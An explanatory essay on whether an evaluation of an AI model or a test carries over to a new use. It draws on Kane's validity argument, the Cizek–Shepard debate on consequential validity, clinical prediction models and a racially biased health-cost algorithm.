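# Whether an AI evaluation for one use still holds when the model is repurposed

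## What changes when an evaluated model is given a new use?

An AI evaluation tests how well, or how safely, a model does something, using a fixed set of cases and a fixed way of running them. Repurposing means using the model for something the evaluation did not cover, with or without changing the model first. It is then unclear how much the old result still applies. Psychologists have debated this question for decades about aptitude tests, as have medical statisticians about risk scores, and most of the terms used to discuss it come from those two fields.

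In an invented example, a developer tests a language model by having it write three-sentence summaries of 1,000 newspaper articles. A scoring program calculates the share of statements in each summary that the article supports, and the average is 96%. A hospital sees this figure, buys access to the model and uses it to draft discharge summaries, which are letters from hospital doctors telling a patient's family doctor what happened on the ward and what should happen next.

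The *source evaluation* is the developer's test, including its cases, conditions and measured outcome. The *new use* is a task or decision outside that test, here drafting discharge letters. The *construct* is the attribute the test's designers wanted to measure, here the ability to summarise faithfully. A model can score well without this ability. For example, a model that copied out the first three sentences of every article would score 100% but would hardly be summarising at all.

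A *criterion* is an outcome that people want the score to predict. For a newspaper, it might be the share of each draft that the editors leave unchanged. The correlation between the scores and that share over many articles is the *validity coefficient*, which ranges from -1 to +1. A coefficient of 0.35 would fall within the range that the US Department of Labor gives as typical for a single employment test, 0.21 to 0.35, even though it looks low. The department notes in its guide for employers that coefficients rarely exceed 0.40, because success in a job depends on so much else. The hospital has a different criterion, perhaps the share of letters that reach the family doctor without a harmful mistake, and nobody has calculated a coefficient for it.

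The *configuration* is the exact system under test: model version, prompt, tools, data sources and any human review. The *validity argument* is the chain of inferences, each with its own evidence, that leads from a score to a conclusion or a decision. The hospital's chain would run roughly as follows: the scoring program counted correctly, so the model would do as well on other articles of the same sort, so it summarises faithfully, so it will summarise clinical notes faithfully, so its drafts will make good letters, so the hospital should use them. The developer's evidence supports only about the first half of this chain. Under the definition of validity in the *Assessment Glossary* of the US National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME), each intended use of a score needs its own evidence. The psychometrician Michael Kane built this principle into a method of validation.

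### What a new use can alter

In *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, Reynolds (2026) describes any evaluation by five features: the object tested, the population of cases, the conditions, the outcome and the period. The decision based on the result is separate, because it depends on values as well as evidence. All five features and the decision differ between the newspaper test and the hospital.

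| | Source evaluation | New use |
|---|---|---|
| System | The model alone, with one prompt | The model, a new prompt, a search tool over patient records, a doctor who checks drafts |
| Cases | Edited news articles | Notes on every patient who leaves the wards |
| Conditions | One clean text at a time | Dozens of notes per patient, full of abbreviations and pasted passages |
| Outcome | Share of statements that the article supports | Whether the family doctor gets the right medicines and plan |
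| Period | One week in March | The next two years |
| Decision | Which model to license | Whether a letter goes out |

When the **system** changes, we can no longer infer that the result applies to what the hospital has installed. If the search tool fails to fetch the note about a penicillin allergy, the draft can be faithful to everything the model received and still be dangerous. Reynolds treats a bare model, a model connected to a database, a finished application and the work that emerges after human review as four different objects, and argues that a shared product name does not establish continuity between them. Sellers of legal research tools made this mistake when they advertised their products as free of hallucination because the products drew on trusted databases. A preregistered test by Magesh and colleagues, which Reynolds cites, then found hallucinations on more than 17% of queries.

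A model that did well on the test examples may do worse on new **cases**, even if they differ only slightly. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes a trial of ovarian cancer models at 17 centres in seven countries. At specialist cancer centres, 26% of patients had a malignant tumour, compared with 10% elsewhere. The models also distinguished malignant from benign tumours better at the specialist centres, with c-statistics of 0.90 to 0.95, compared with 0.85 to 0.93 elsewhere. (The c-statistic measures how well a model separates cases from non-cases; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.) The loss was modest, but these hospitals were all treating the same disease, so we can't use it to estimate how much worse a model would do if it moved from newspapers to hospital wards.

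A change in **conditions** can do more harm, because the model may have depended on the old ones all along. Van Calster and colleagues describe a model that predicted hip fractures from X-rays with a c-statistic of 0.78. When researchers compared patients with and without fractures who were similar in age, weight and history, the figure fell to 0.67. When they also matched the scanner and the priority of the order, it fell to 0.52, close to chance. Much of the model's apparent accuracy came from the circumstances in which hospitals took the X-rays. The newspaper test has a similar weakness, because journalists usually put the main point first and ward notes follow no such rule.

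An evaluation result also depends on the scoring program. Such programs often rely on a model that judges whether one text supports another. *From Structured Records to Patient Narratives* (2026) lists worse performance on new subject matter among their known limits. If a hospital ran the developer's scorer on its own drafts and got the same 96% as the developer, it could not assume that the score meant the same thing.

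The hospital's plan is weakest on the **outcome**. In *Discharge Summary Generation Is Not Just Summarization*, Dua, Wolff and colleagues (2026) broke physicians' discharge summaries for 200 hospital admissions into 33,522 facts and checked each against the earlier notes. The notes supported only 18.8% of them. The rest may be decisions made at discharge, follow-up plans, the physician's synthesis, or things nobody had written down. So a model that summarised the notes perfectly would still recover less than a fifth of what the physicians wrote.

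Dua and colleagues also had two models draft summaries from the same notes, and scored how much the drafts overlapped with what doctors wrote, on a scale from 0 to 1. The models averaged 0.255 and 0.236 on facts supported by the notes, but only 0.030 and 0.026 on other facts. Across admissions, the scores for the two kinds of fact correlated at only 0.22 and 0.17. Recovering what the notes contain is the closest task here to what the newspaper test measured, and a model's score on it poorly predicts its score on the rest of the letter.

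These numbers warrant some caution. A language model did the sorting and accepted only direct support, so a doctor's reasonable inference from the notes counted as unsupported. Overlap with the doctor's letter also doesn't show that a draft is correct. Both drafting models date from 2024, and newer ones may well infer more. But a better drafting model would not change the 18.8%, because that figure describes the doctors' letters and the notes behind them.

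Over **time**, one inference from a model's output can become invalid while another still holds. EuroSCORE is a formula that estimates a patient's risk of dying in hospital after heart surgery. Van Calster and colleagues report its results for 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. Over that period, the average predicted risk rose from 5.6% to 7.6%, while the share of patients who died fell from 4.1% to 2.8%. Yet its c-statistic showed no steady decline, so it still ranked patients by risk about as well as before. A surgeon could still have used it to judge which of two patients was in more danger, but quoting its percentage to a patient would have been badly misleading. Successful use of a model can also make its forecasts look wrong, because doctors who act on a high predicted risk may prevent the event.

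Finally, a new use can change the **decision** about how many errors are acceptable. Suppose the hospital starts by having a doctor check every draft, is pleased with the results, and then lets routine letters go out unchecked. The drafts are no worse than before, but the hospital can now tolerate fewer errors in them, and it can't get that limit from a test score. In a worked example by Reynolds, a law firm accepts an AI research assistant only if fewer than 3% of its memos still contain a serious defect after review. The firm chooses the 3% limit and has to defend it.

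### Three kinds of repurposing

These changes tend to arrive in bundles, and three bundles are common enough to need names.

The mildest change is using **the same model for a new population**. For example, the newspaper's model might start summarising a sister paper's articles. *Targeted validation* (Sperrin, Riley and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of T-MACS, a model that predicts heart attacks in emergency patients with chest pain, which its developers built and checked in Manchester. A London hospital could use the same formula but would still need evidence from London. Sperrin and colleagues want people to call models "validated for" a named population and setting, instead of just "validated".

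When the original and new settings are similar and the model has already performed steadily across many sites, a careful review of the existing studies may be enough without a new one. The Department of Labor applies similar reasoning to job tests. A writing test for college seniors may suit managers, because the two groups need only be sufficiently similar. This seems right, because when only the population changes, everyone still agrees on what a good result is, and data can settle the remaining doubt.

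When **the same model is used for a new decision**, more data of the kind already collected may not help. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) describes a hypothetical employer whose model forecasts how long people stay in a job. The employer reads a short forecast as a sign of poor diligence and rejects the applicant. That conclusion can be baseless even if the forecast is accurate, because how long people stay also depends on working conditions and on what other jobs are open to them. Nor would an accurate forecast show that using it to hire gives the employer a better workforce, because that is a claim about the effects of a policy. The hospital would have the same problem if it used its draft letters to choose which patients get a follow-up call, because a draft might mention no problems either because the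 patient has none or because the notes lack detail.

This kind of change is probably the easiest to overlook, because there is no new version number or data source to prompt another test.

**A modified model for a new task** at least looks new. The hospital's project is an example, since it has rewritten the prompt and added a search tool, and might also train the model further on old letters. The system, the cases and the outcome all change at once, so the 96% is little more than a reason to shortlist the model for its own test.

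### The portability trap

Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, trace this kind of mistake to a habit of computer science that they call the portability trap. People fall into it when they move a tool from the social setting it was built for to another and don't see that it may be "misleading, inaccurate, or otherwise do harm" there. Programmers learn to admire code that works anywhere, and machine learning practitioners sort problems by their form. Predicting reoffending, loan default and bad hires are all "classification", so one method appears to fit all three. The hospital, though competent, made this mistake because both of its tasks are called "summarising".

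Selbst and colleagues' argument about fairness implies that a tool properly designed around one court's judges and local rules may not suit a court in another jurisdiction, even when the task is the same. Statistical methods for adapting a model to new data help only partly, because they treat a new context as a shift in the data and leave out how people there will behave. Selbst and colleagues cite the anthropologist Madeleine Akrich, who studied generators and light bulbs that French engineers had designed and that failed in West Africa. The engineers had not considered how villages would share a generator or pay for the electricity.

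The paper is conceptual and does not measure how often tools fail when they are moved to a new setting. Its examples are not enough to support its claim that portable design will "almost always" undo fairness. For a narrower property, such as predictive accuracy, Sperrin and colleagues' advice implies that transfer sometimes works and that researchers can check whether it has.

The trap also depends on a tool having an original context of use, and the most widely used AI models have none. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines general-purpose AI as models and systems that can perform a variety of tasks. It classes GPT-5 as a model and ChatGPT as a system that combines several models with a chat interface and web access. The report describes development as a series of stages that different companies may carry out. For example, one company trains a model, and another adds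 a prompt, a filter and a database and sells a customer service chatbot. New uses are routine for such products. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that developers may not anticipate every application of a model, and that new tools or instructions can change what a deployed model can do.

The original testers cannot cover every use, so buyers rely on whatever results are public. According to *BenchBrowser* (2026), practitioners often assume that public benchmarks can stand in for their own use. It presents a tool for checking this, which retrieves the relevant test items from more than 20 benchmarks. When the intended use was writing programming functions, the items leaned heavily towards Python, and the ranking of the models changed from one subset of items to another. Even careful experiments with human users support only narrow conclusions. *Principles and Guidelines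 for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) advises readers to treat a single trial as informative about "a specific configuration", and asks researchers to state which people, tasks and workplaces they mean their findings to cover.

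## What must be shown again when a test is put to a new use?

Even if every evaluation result holds only for one configuration and one set of tasks, in practice nobody evaluates a new use from scratch. Researchers in educational and psychological testing have a method for sorting old evidence into what they can keep and what they must replace. The method depends on a change in how they define validity, which took several decades.

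### From valid tests to supported interpretations

Under the American Psychological Association's first recommendations on tests, published in 1954, a test was valid if it could achieve its stated aims. *Actual Interpretations and Use of Scores as Aspects of Validity*, by O'Leary, Hattie and Griffin, describes the three types of validity then in use: content validity if the test's questions covered the subject, criterion validity if its scores matched an outcome such as job performance, and construct validity if it captured the attribute it was meant to measure. The type chosen usually depended on the kind of test, with content validity used for school achievement tests and criterion validity for hiring tests. A test could therefore be judged valid on the basis of one type and still be called valid when somebody used its scores for something else.

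The psychologist Edward Cureton wrote in 1951 that a test might have high validity for one purpose and low validity for another (quoted in Shepard 2016, *Evaluating test validity*). Lee Cronbach, who had developed the idea of construct validity with Paul Meehl in 1955, went further in 1971, arguing that testers validate an interpretation of the data and never the test itself. By 1988 he was describing validation as an argument that testers have to make and defend.

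Shepard argues that court rulings also pushed the field in this direction by making experts rethink their definition. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the US Supreme Court ruled against a company that used intelligence tests to choose people for better jobs. The tests had a discriminatory effect on Black workers, and the company had no evidence that the scores were related to job performance. Chief Justice Burger wrote that a test must "measure the person for the job and not the person in the abstract". After that ruling, it was no longer enough to show that a test measured intelligence.

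Samuel Messick drew these ideas together in 1989 by defining validity as a single overall judgement of how well evidence and theory support the inferences and actions that people base on test scores. The old types of validity became types of evidence for this judgement. Because the definition includes actions, a test's validity depends partly on how the test is used. Psychologists still dispute whether use belongs in the definition.

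The chapter *Validity* (AERA, APA and NCME, 2014) of the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, which three American professional associations publish jointly, gives the current consensus definition. It defines validity as how well theory and evidence support a particular reading of the scores for a particular purpose. A single mathematics score could be read as three separate claims: that a student will benefit from a certain kind of teaching, has mastered the curriculum, or will probably cope with college work. The chapter calls the phrase "the validity of the test" incorrect, much as Sperrin and colleagues object to calling a medical model simply "validated".

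### Kane's four steps

This definition identifies what needs support but gives little help with checking it. In Michael Kane's method, the tester first writes an *interpretation/use argument*, which states every inference from a person's performance to the decision as an if-then statement. The tester then weighs the evidence for each statement in a validity argument.

Writing the inferences down exposes assumptions that nobody has tested. Shepard describes Kane's example of a college that uses an algebra test to send students either to calculus or to a remedial algebra course. The college assumes that calculus requires algebra, that the test covers the right algebra, and that the remedial course teaches it. Less obviously, it also assumes that high scorers would do no better in calculus if they took the remedial course first. If they would do better, the college should send everyone to the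 remedial course and doesn't need the test. Even a perfect correlation between test scores and calculus grades couldn't show whether high scorers would benefit from the remedial course.

Most such arguments have four steps.

*Scoring* turns what a person did into a number. It requires sensible marking rules and markers who follow them. A tester can support this step by having experts review the answer key, measuring how often two markers agree, and checking that irrelevant features such as handwriting don't affect the marks.

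*Generalization* is the inference from a person's score on one set of questions, on one day, to the average they would get over many similar tests. The evidence for it is a representative sample of questions and a study of reliability, which is how consistent scores are when people retake the test or take another version.

*Extrapolation* is the inference from performance on test questions to performance outside the test. A learner who would score 90% on any version of a written driving test may still be unable to park, so the evidence for generalization can be good while the evidence for extrapolation is poor. To support extrapolation, experts can compare the questions with the real tasks, and researchers can correlate scores with a criterion. They can also ask test takers how they reached their answers. This matters in a test of mathematical reasoning, because students may have applied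 a memorised procedure that works only on questions of that type instead of reasoning.

The *decision* step goes from a belief about a person to an action. It requires a defensible pass mark and some reason to think that acting on the score does more good than the alternatives. The college's assumption about high scorers belongs to this step.

Strong evidence for one step doesn't make up for missing evidence at another. In the newspaper example, the developer's evidence covered scoring and generalization, but most of the hospital's problems arose at extrapolation and decision.

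### One biology score, two uses

In *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, Cizek asks whether schools should use an end-of-course biology test to award high school diplomas. Shepard dismisses the example as absurd. The policy is odd, but the example shows well how the argument can change while the test stays exactly the same.

Suppose a state marks the test out of 100, with a pass mark of 60. At first, schools use the result only to tell students and teachers who has mastered the course. Later, the state refuses a diploma to anyone who scores below 60.

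The **scoring** evidence carries over. If the markers agreed with each other and applied the right key, a 64 is still a 64.

For **generalization**, the state can keep its data but has to judge them again. Suppose the standard error of measurement is 4 points, the typical gap between one score and the student's average over many versions of the test. If these errors follow a normal curve, a student whose average is 64 will score below 60 on about 16% of attempts. In a progress report this does little harm, since a teacher who knows the student can ignore an odd result. Under the new policy, about one such student in six loses a diploma because of measurement error.

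The state could allow a retake. If the errors on the two attempts are independent, the chance that this student fails both is about 2.5%. But the chance that a student whose average is 56 passes by luck rises from 16% to 29%. The state can calculate these figures from the old reliability study without testing anyone, but it has to decide which of the two mistakes is worse. It may also need a separate estimate of the error for students near the pass mark of 60, because the error there can be larger than the average for all students.

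**Extrapolation** needs new evidence. To report mastery, the state has to show that the questions cover the biology course, including any laboratory work that a written test might miss. A diploma usually certifies much more than biology, and a student can be weak in biology and strong in everything else. To deny diplomas based on this test, the state would need evidence that students who fail it have also failed to learn what a diploma stands for.

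Suppose the state claims less for the test and makes biology one of several requirements. The old evidence on content may still be wrong for the new purpose. The *Validity* chapter allows a test for comparing states to include topics that some schools neglect, because policymakers want to know about the neglect. A test that decides who graduates should cover only what students had the opportunity to learn. If a school never taught genetics, a student's low genetics score is accurate in a report on mastery but is a poor reason to refuse the student a diploma.

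The **decision** step must be justified almost from scratch. The original decision was to send out a report, and the main check was whether its readers understood it. O'Leary and colleagues cite several studies in which people had difficulty reading score reports as the test developers intended. The new decision needs a reason for setting the pass mark at 60 and evidence that refusing diplomas achieves something, such as getting students the extra teaching they need.

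The *Validity* chapter describes a similar problem in a hypothetical school district that tests children before kindergarten and keeps out those with low scores. High scores may well predict good performance in kindergarten, but that isn't enough to support a claim that the policy is best for the children, because the low scorers might gain the most from attending.

| Step | Reporting mastery of biology | Awarding diplomas | What the state can reuse |
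|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring | Markers applied the right key | The same | All of the evidence, if testing conditions stay the same |
| Generalization | The score would be similar on another version | The student would fall on the same side of 60 on another version | The data, but with a stricter limit on error |
| Extrapolation | The questions cover the course | The score reflects what a diploma certifies, and students had the chance to learn it | Part of the content review |
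| Decision | Readers understand the report | Refusing a diploma at this pass mark does more good than harm | Almost nothing |

The condition in the first row can easily fail. Once diplomas depend on the test, teachers have a reason to drill students on its format. Shepard cites several studies of high-stakes testing in which schools moved teaching time to the tested subjects and had students practise on imitations of the test, which inflated the scores. A student who scores 64 might then know less biology than one who scored 64 before the policy changed. The old evidence came from students who had little reason to prepare this way, so the state should check again after a year or two.

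A different new use would fail at different steps. If the state used class averages to rate teachers, generalization would be easier to defend because averaging reduces random error. The standard error would fall from 4 points for one student to 0.8 for the average of a class of 25, if the students' errors are independent. Extrapolation would be harder to defend, since the average also depends on what the students knew before the teacher taught them. So the state can't draw up one list of reusable evidence for the biology test, and has to go through the four steps again for each use.

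### Standard 1.4

Under the 1999 version of the associations' Standard 1.4, if someone uses a test in a way that nobody has validated, "it is incumbent on the user to justify the new use", with new evidence if necessary (California State Personnel Board, *Summary of the Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, 2003). The user here is the school, employer or clinic that acts on the scores.

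The 2014 version applies to the interpretation of a score for a given use, whereas the 1999 version applied to the use of a test. The user must now justify "the new interpretation for that use", which makes the rule consistent with the definition of validity. The 2014 version also adds the words "providing a rationale", so a user who decides that the old data are enough now clearly has to explain why, a duty that was arguably already implicit in "justify".

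Neither version specifies how much new evidence is necessary. According to the official comment on the 2014 text, this is a matter of professional judgement and may depend on experience with similar uses and on the quality and relevance of the existing data. This is sensible, since a small change shouldn't require a large study, but it means the organisation that wants the new use also judges how much evidence it needs, which is a weakness. The *Standards* are not law, as the California State Personnel Board points out, so any legal duty has to come from elsewhere.

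Developers must still supply evidence for the uses they recommend. Under Standard 1.3, they must also say clearly when nobody has evaluated a common or likely interpretation, and strongly caution users against relying on it. In the kindergarten example, the developer has to show that the test measures readiness, and the district has to evaluate its own admissions policy. This division is reasonable because a developer can foresee only some new uses, and the district knows what happens to the children it turns away.

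No newer edition of the 2014 *Standards* had appeared by April 2026. AERA's *Members of the Joint Committee for the Revision of the Standards* (2024) announced the group revising it. The programme for NCME's *2026 Annual Meeting* (2026) lists a session for 10 April on the foundations part, which contains the validity chapter. At a companion session on test development and scoring, AERA and NCME planned to present major proposed changes and hear members' concerns. In *Results of NCME Survey on Revisions to the 2014 Standards*, respondents asked for the new edition to address AI and machine learning.

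### Does the method ask too much?

Each new use reopens all four steps, and each step needs its own evidence, so the work is substantial. Cizek, who wants to separate the meaning of a score from the justification for using it, complains that nobody has produced the complete summary of evidence that the theory calls for. Shepard replies that he should be looking for a programme of research rather than a single publication. One of her examples is a National Research Council panel that reported in 1982 on the use of IQ tests to place children in special education. The panel asked whether the special classes helped the children, and reasoned that if they didn't, no test could be valid for sending children there. But Shepard concedes that complete syntheses are rare, and few test users are as large as the National Research Council.

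The evidence on compliance mostly supports the complaint. Della-Piana, Gardner and Mayne (2018), in *Toward a Dialogue*, report that their own study and two others found low compliance with parts of the *Standards*. The weak areas were evidence about the effects of testing, evidence about how test takers reach their answers, and the validity argument itself. The first two mainly support the decision and extrapolation steps, where the diploma policy most needed evidence. A school that wants to reuse a test may therefore find little in a thick technical manual about the steps that have changed.

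Low compliance doesn't prove that the method is impossible to follow. Della-Piana and colleagues also mention that private companies own many tests and restrict access to the materials and data, which would hinder reviewers whatever validity theory they used. At least one testing programme has done much of what Kane recommends. The Center for Assessment's *Exploring Validity Theory in Practice* describes how Steve Ferrara and colleagues at the testing organisation Cognia structured their technical documentation around a validity argument, then summarised the evidence for the intended uses in a "validity scorecard", although they were evaluating their own programme.

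Kane replies that more ambitious claims need more evidence. To report that a student answered 64 questions out of 100 correctly, a school needs little more than accurate marking. To say that the student has mastered biology, it also needs to support generalization and extrapolation. To refuse the student a diploma, it needs to support all four steps. Similarly, according to the *Validity* chapter, higher stakes may call for higher standards of evidence. The chapter also allows testers to stop gathering evidence once they can defend a provisional judgement.

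This answers the complaint for modest uses, but a user can't always choose a modest claim. Almost no one would dispute the state's claim that a student scored 58 on a biology test, but that claim alone gives no reason to withhold a diploma. The state could instead make the decision less drastic, for example by letting students who fail the test qualify through their coursework. It would then need less evidence about the test, because a low score alone would no longer keep a student from graduating, but it would need some evidence about the coursework.

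When there is money for only one or two studies, Shepard advises spending it on the most important claims. In 1989, Cronbach mocked the habit of using whatever data are at hand as the "raking together of miscellaneous correlations". For the diploma policy, a useful study would follow students who scored just below and just above 60, and find out whether those who were refused a diploma got any help. Another check of reliability would be less useful, though easier because the state already has the scores on file.

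## Do the consequences of a new use count towards validity?

Almost everyone who writes about testing would want the state to find out what happened to the students it refused diplomas. But they disagree about what the answer would show. Suppose half of those students dropped out of school. Some psychologists would count this against the validity of the biology test as a basis for diplomas, while others would say that the test was as valid as before and that the state had a bad policy.

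In psychology, *consequential validity* is the idea that the effects of using a test bear on its validity. Samuel Messick, whose definition of validity covers actions as well as inferences, gave the idea its best-known form. In 1989 he divided validity into a four-cell table, with one cell for the social consequences of using a test. He didn't think every bad outcome made a test invalid. Shepard reports in her 1993 review of validity theory that he was especially concerned about harm to a group when something irrelevant to the attribute being measured had probably affected the scores.

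Shepard wants validation to start from what people say the testing will achieve. She compares older ideas of validity to a law requiring truthful labels, and the current idea to the approval of a new drug, for which researchers must study both the intended effects and the side effects. She wrote in 2016, though, that validity does not include a test's price or whether a school district can afford enough computers to run it. But if students write worse because they aren't used to the computers, that is a validity problem.

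### The case for separating meaning from use

The testing specialist James Popham summed up the opposing view in the title of a 1997 article, which called consequential validity the right concern but the wrong concept. William Mehrens made the point that same year with the example of a man who has a high reading on a PSA test, a blood test that doctors use to look for prostate cancer. Whether the reading is an accurate sign of cancer and what happens to the man after treatment are separate questions. "To confound them seems unwise," Mehrens wrote, in a passage that Cizek quotes with approval.

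A presentation published by NAGB, the board that oversees the US national school tests, gives a starker example. Scientists invent a very accurate cancer test, and then many of the people who test positive kill themselves. The deaths would be a strong reason to change how doctors deliver the results, or even to stop testing, but no reason to doubt that the patients had cancer.

Cizek argues more generally that the accepted definition of validity treats two questions as one: what scores mean, and whether anyone should use them for a given purpose. Evidence on one doesn't answer the other. If the biology requirement persuaded more students to stay in school, that benefit wouldn't show that the test questions matched the biology course. Even a perfect match wouldn't show that the state should withhold diplomas. Cizek thinks nobody can combine the answers into the single overall judgement that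 Messick asked for, because plenty of evidence on one question can't make up for a lack of it on the other.

He does think that whether to use a test depends on what its scores mean. It would be reckless to act on scores that nobody understands, so justifying a use requires evidence of what they mean, though that evidence is never enough on its own. A tester should therefore establish the meaning first, then make a separate case for each use, based on its consequences, its costs, the alternatives to testing, and fairness.

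Cizek looks to programme evaluation for methods. That field studies whether public programmes work and are worth the money. He does care about consequences, and complains that without rigorous standards for justifying a use, the most powerful and best-funded parties tend to decide which uses are legitimate.

He also allows that consequences occasionally reveal something about meaning. His example, from the industrial psychologist Robert Guion, is a test of how fast men and women could pack golf balls into cartons from an assembly line. The line ran very close to the packers, which suited the women, whose arms were shorter on average, but left the men too cramped to move quickly. More men than women failed, which was a clue that the test depended on arm length as well as packing speed, because its designer had specified the construct badly.

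Cizek adds, correctly, that the women really were faster under those conditions and that the men's failures didn't change this. But if a company used the same test in another factory, where the line stood a foot further back, the test could turn away some of the fastest packers.

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, remove even more from the definition. They call a test valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. Validity in this sense doesn't depend on how the test is used. They also accept that a valid test doesn't have to be reliable, predict well or be free of bias, although most people expect these things of one.

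The definition is clear but easy to meet. Shepard objects that it can't deal with scores with several causes, such as intelligence and practice on similar questions. Taken literally, it would make an intelligence test valid as long as intelligence had some effect on the scores, even if practice had a much larger one.

### Can a score mean anything apart from a use?

Shepard's main reply to Cizek is that researchers can't even choose their evidence about meaning until they know the use. Cizek lists studies of how well a test matches the curriculum as evidence about meaning, but the relevant curriculum depends on the use. A researcher measuring a district's progress towards new state standards would compare the questions with those standards, whereas a diploma test has to match what the students were taught. Similarly, a mathematics problem about the weight of snow on a roof might work well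 in a Colorado classroom but would be unfair in a test comparing Colorado with Florida.

Sometimes the use is already part of the construct. Cizek asks whether scores on the SAT, an American college admissions test, measure preparation for success in college, and treats the admissions decision separately. Shepard points out that checking whether the scores measure preparation would require looking at how high scorers do in college. If many of them still needed a remedial writing course, this would count against both that interpretation of the scores and their use in admissions.

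The name of a construct can also push people towards a decision. In her 1993 review, Shepard discusses the Gesell School Readiness Screening Test, whose developers said it measured "developmental maturity". The label suggests a biological trait that needs time to unfold, so it seemed reasonable to have low scorers wait before starting school. Yet the scores correlated almost as strongly with an intelligence test (0.61) as with a set of developmental tasks (0.64). If the developers had called it an intelligence test, parents might have asked what the children had had the chance to learn, and whether teaching would help more than waiting.

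These examples are good evidence that researchers should investigate meaning with a use in mind, but they don't show that meaning and effects are the same. Once the state has chosen a curriculum, a reviewer can compare the questions with it without knowing what happened to the students who failed. Cizek could accept most of Shepard's examples and just re-examine what the scores mean for each new interpretation, as he already recommends.

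Shepard also argues that judges, parents and policymakers take "valid" to mean something like "adequate for its purpose", and that testing experts taught them to use the word in serious decisions. In *Larry P. v. Riles* (1972), a federal court in California stopped schools from using IQ tests to place Black children in classes for the "educable mentally retarded". The school district said that children who scored below 75 couldn't benefit from ordinary classes. The judge accepted that wrongly placed children suffered lasting harm, partly because the special classes taught social skills and grooming more than academic subjects. An expert who told the court that the test was valid, meaning only that it measured intelligence, would have misled the court. Shepard calls this kind of move a bait and switch. But an expert could avoid it by saying what the test was valid for and admitting that nobody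 had shown the placements helped.

The broad definition also has an awkward result. *Living in a Post-Validity World* (DePascale, 2016) describes a proposal by Andrew Ho to judge a school accountability system by experiment. Researchers would introduce the system in some places but not others, then compare how much students learned. The experiment would answer Shepard's question about whether the testing achieves its aims, but DePascale finds it hard to see what that has to do with measurement. If schools improved only because they feared a bad rating, the system would pass even if the test questions were poor.

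### An accurate forecast of the wrong thing

A well-known health-care algorithm is a good case for comparing the two views. Many American health systems give patients with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. This help is expensive, so the health systems use commercial algorithms to find suitable patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the most widely used. The algorithm used a year of a patient's insurance claims, but not their race, to predict their total medical costs for the next year.

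The study covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. Patients who scored above the 97th percentile automatically qualified for consideration, and doctors reviewed those above the 55th. The researchers compared the scores with patients' later costs and with their health, which they assessed from diagnoses, laboratory results and measurements such as blood pressure.

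The algorithm predicted costs about equally well for Black and White patients. Among patients with the top 5% of scores, average costs in the following year were $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. But Black patients were much sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, they averaged 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. They also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia.

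Both findings can be true because Black patients' health care costs an average of $1,801 a year less than that of White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including difficulty getting to appointments, distrust of the health system and doctors' perceptions of Black patients.

To estimate the effect on selection, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it, until Black and White patients at the threshold were equally ill. This raised the Black share of patients who qualified automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%.

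They then trained three models of their own in the same way, each to predict a different outcome, and looked at the 3% of patients with the highest scores under each.

| What the model predicted | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
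| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The share of Black patients selected nearly doubled from the first model to the last, even though all three models predicted every outcome reasonably well. A buyer looking only at accuracy might not have cared much which one to use.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 patients across the country. At the same risk scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than White patients. When the manufacturer and the researchers changed the target from cost to a combination of cost and health, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

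### Where each side finds the fault

This algorithm's stated goal was always to find patients with complex health needs, so it had not been repurposed. But the evidence for it did not match its use, as happens in repurposing. The Society of Actuaries evaluated ten widely used algorithms, including this one, on how well they predicted cost. Hospitals then relied on the algorithm to find the patients who most needed care.

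Hospitals used the scores to direct help to the patients who needed it most, and the scores did this badly. For those who agree with Shepard, this means the scores were not valid for that use, even though they predicted cost accurately.

On Cizek's account, where the fault lies depends on what the score is supposed to mean. If it means expected cost, the interpretation is sound and the mistake was using the score to choose patients. He lists unequal effects on different groups under fairness, as evidence about use. If the score means medical need, the interpretation is wrong, and a comparison with medical records is ordinary validity evidence that he would accept without any appeal to consequences. Because the algorithm's stated goal was to predict health needs, I think it makes more sense to fault the interpretation.

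Under the definition from Borsboom and colleagues, the algorithm could, oddly, count as a valid but biased measure of medical need. Sicker patients do tend to get higher scores, and illness is presumably part of the reason. That may be consistent, but a hospital manager who was told only that the algorithm was "valid" would be badly misinformed.

The case partly supports both sides. Black patients made up 11.9% of the sample but 17.7% of those who qualified automatically, so an auditor who looked only at who qualified might have concluded that the algorithm favoured them. The researchers found the problem only when they compared the scores with patients' health, which supports Cizek's insistence on evidence about what scores mean. But they knew to make that comparison because they knew what hospitals used the scores for. Someone using the same scores to plan a budget would have had little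 reason to check them against health, which supports Shepard's view.

Even with a better prediction target, hospitals still assume that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most from extra help. Obermeyer and colleagues identify this as an assumption, and predicting illness more accurately doesn't test it. Some very sick patients may gain little from another nurse, while some healthier patients may avoid a crisis with that help. Shepard and Cizek would both want a study of who benefits, but Shepard would call it validity evidence and Cizek would call it justification for using the model.

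### What the dispute changes for repurposing

The two sides would therefore ask for much the same studies before a new use. In her 1993 review, Shepard imagines a test of language development that researchers designed to compare young children across cultures. Schools later want to use it to identify children with learning difficulties. They need to know how accurate the test is for low scorers, whether the help they offer works, and how far family background affects the scores. The earlier research is still relevant, but it doesn't cover these questions. Cizek would also require a new case for the new use.

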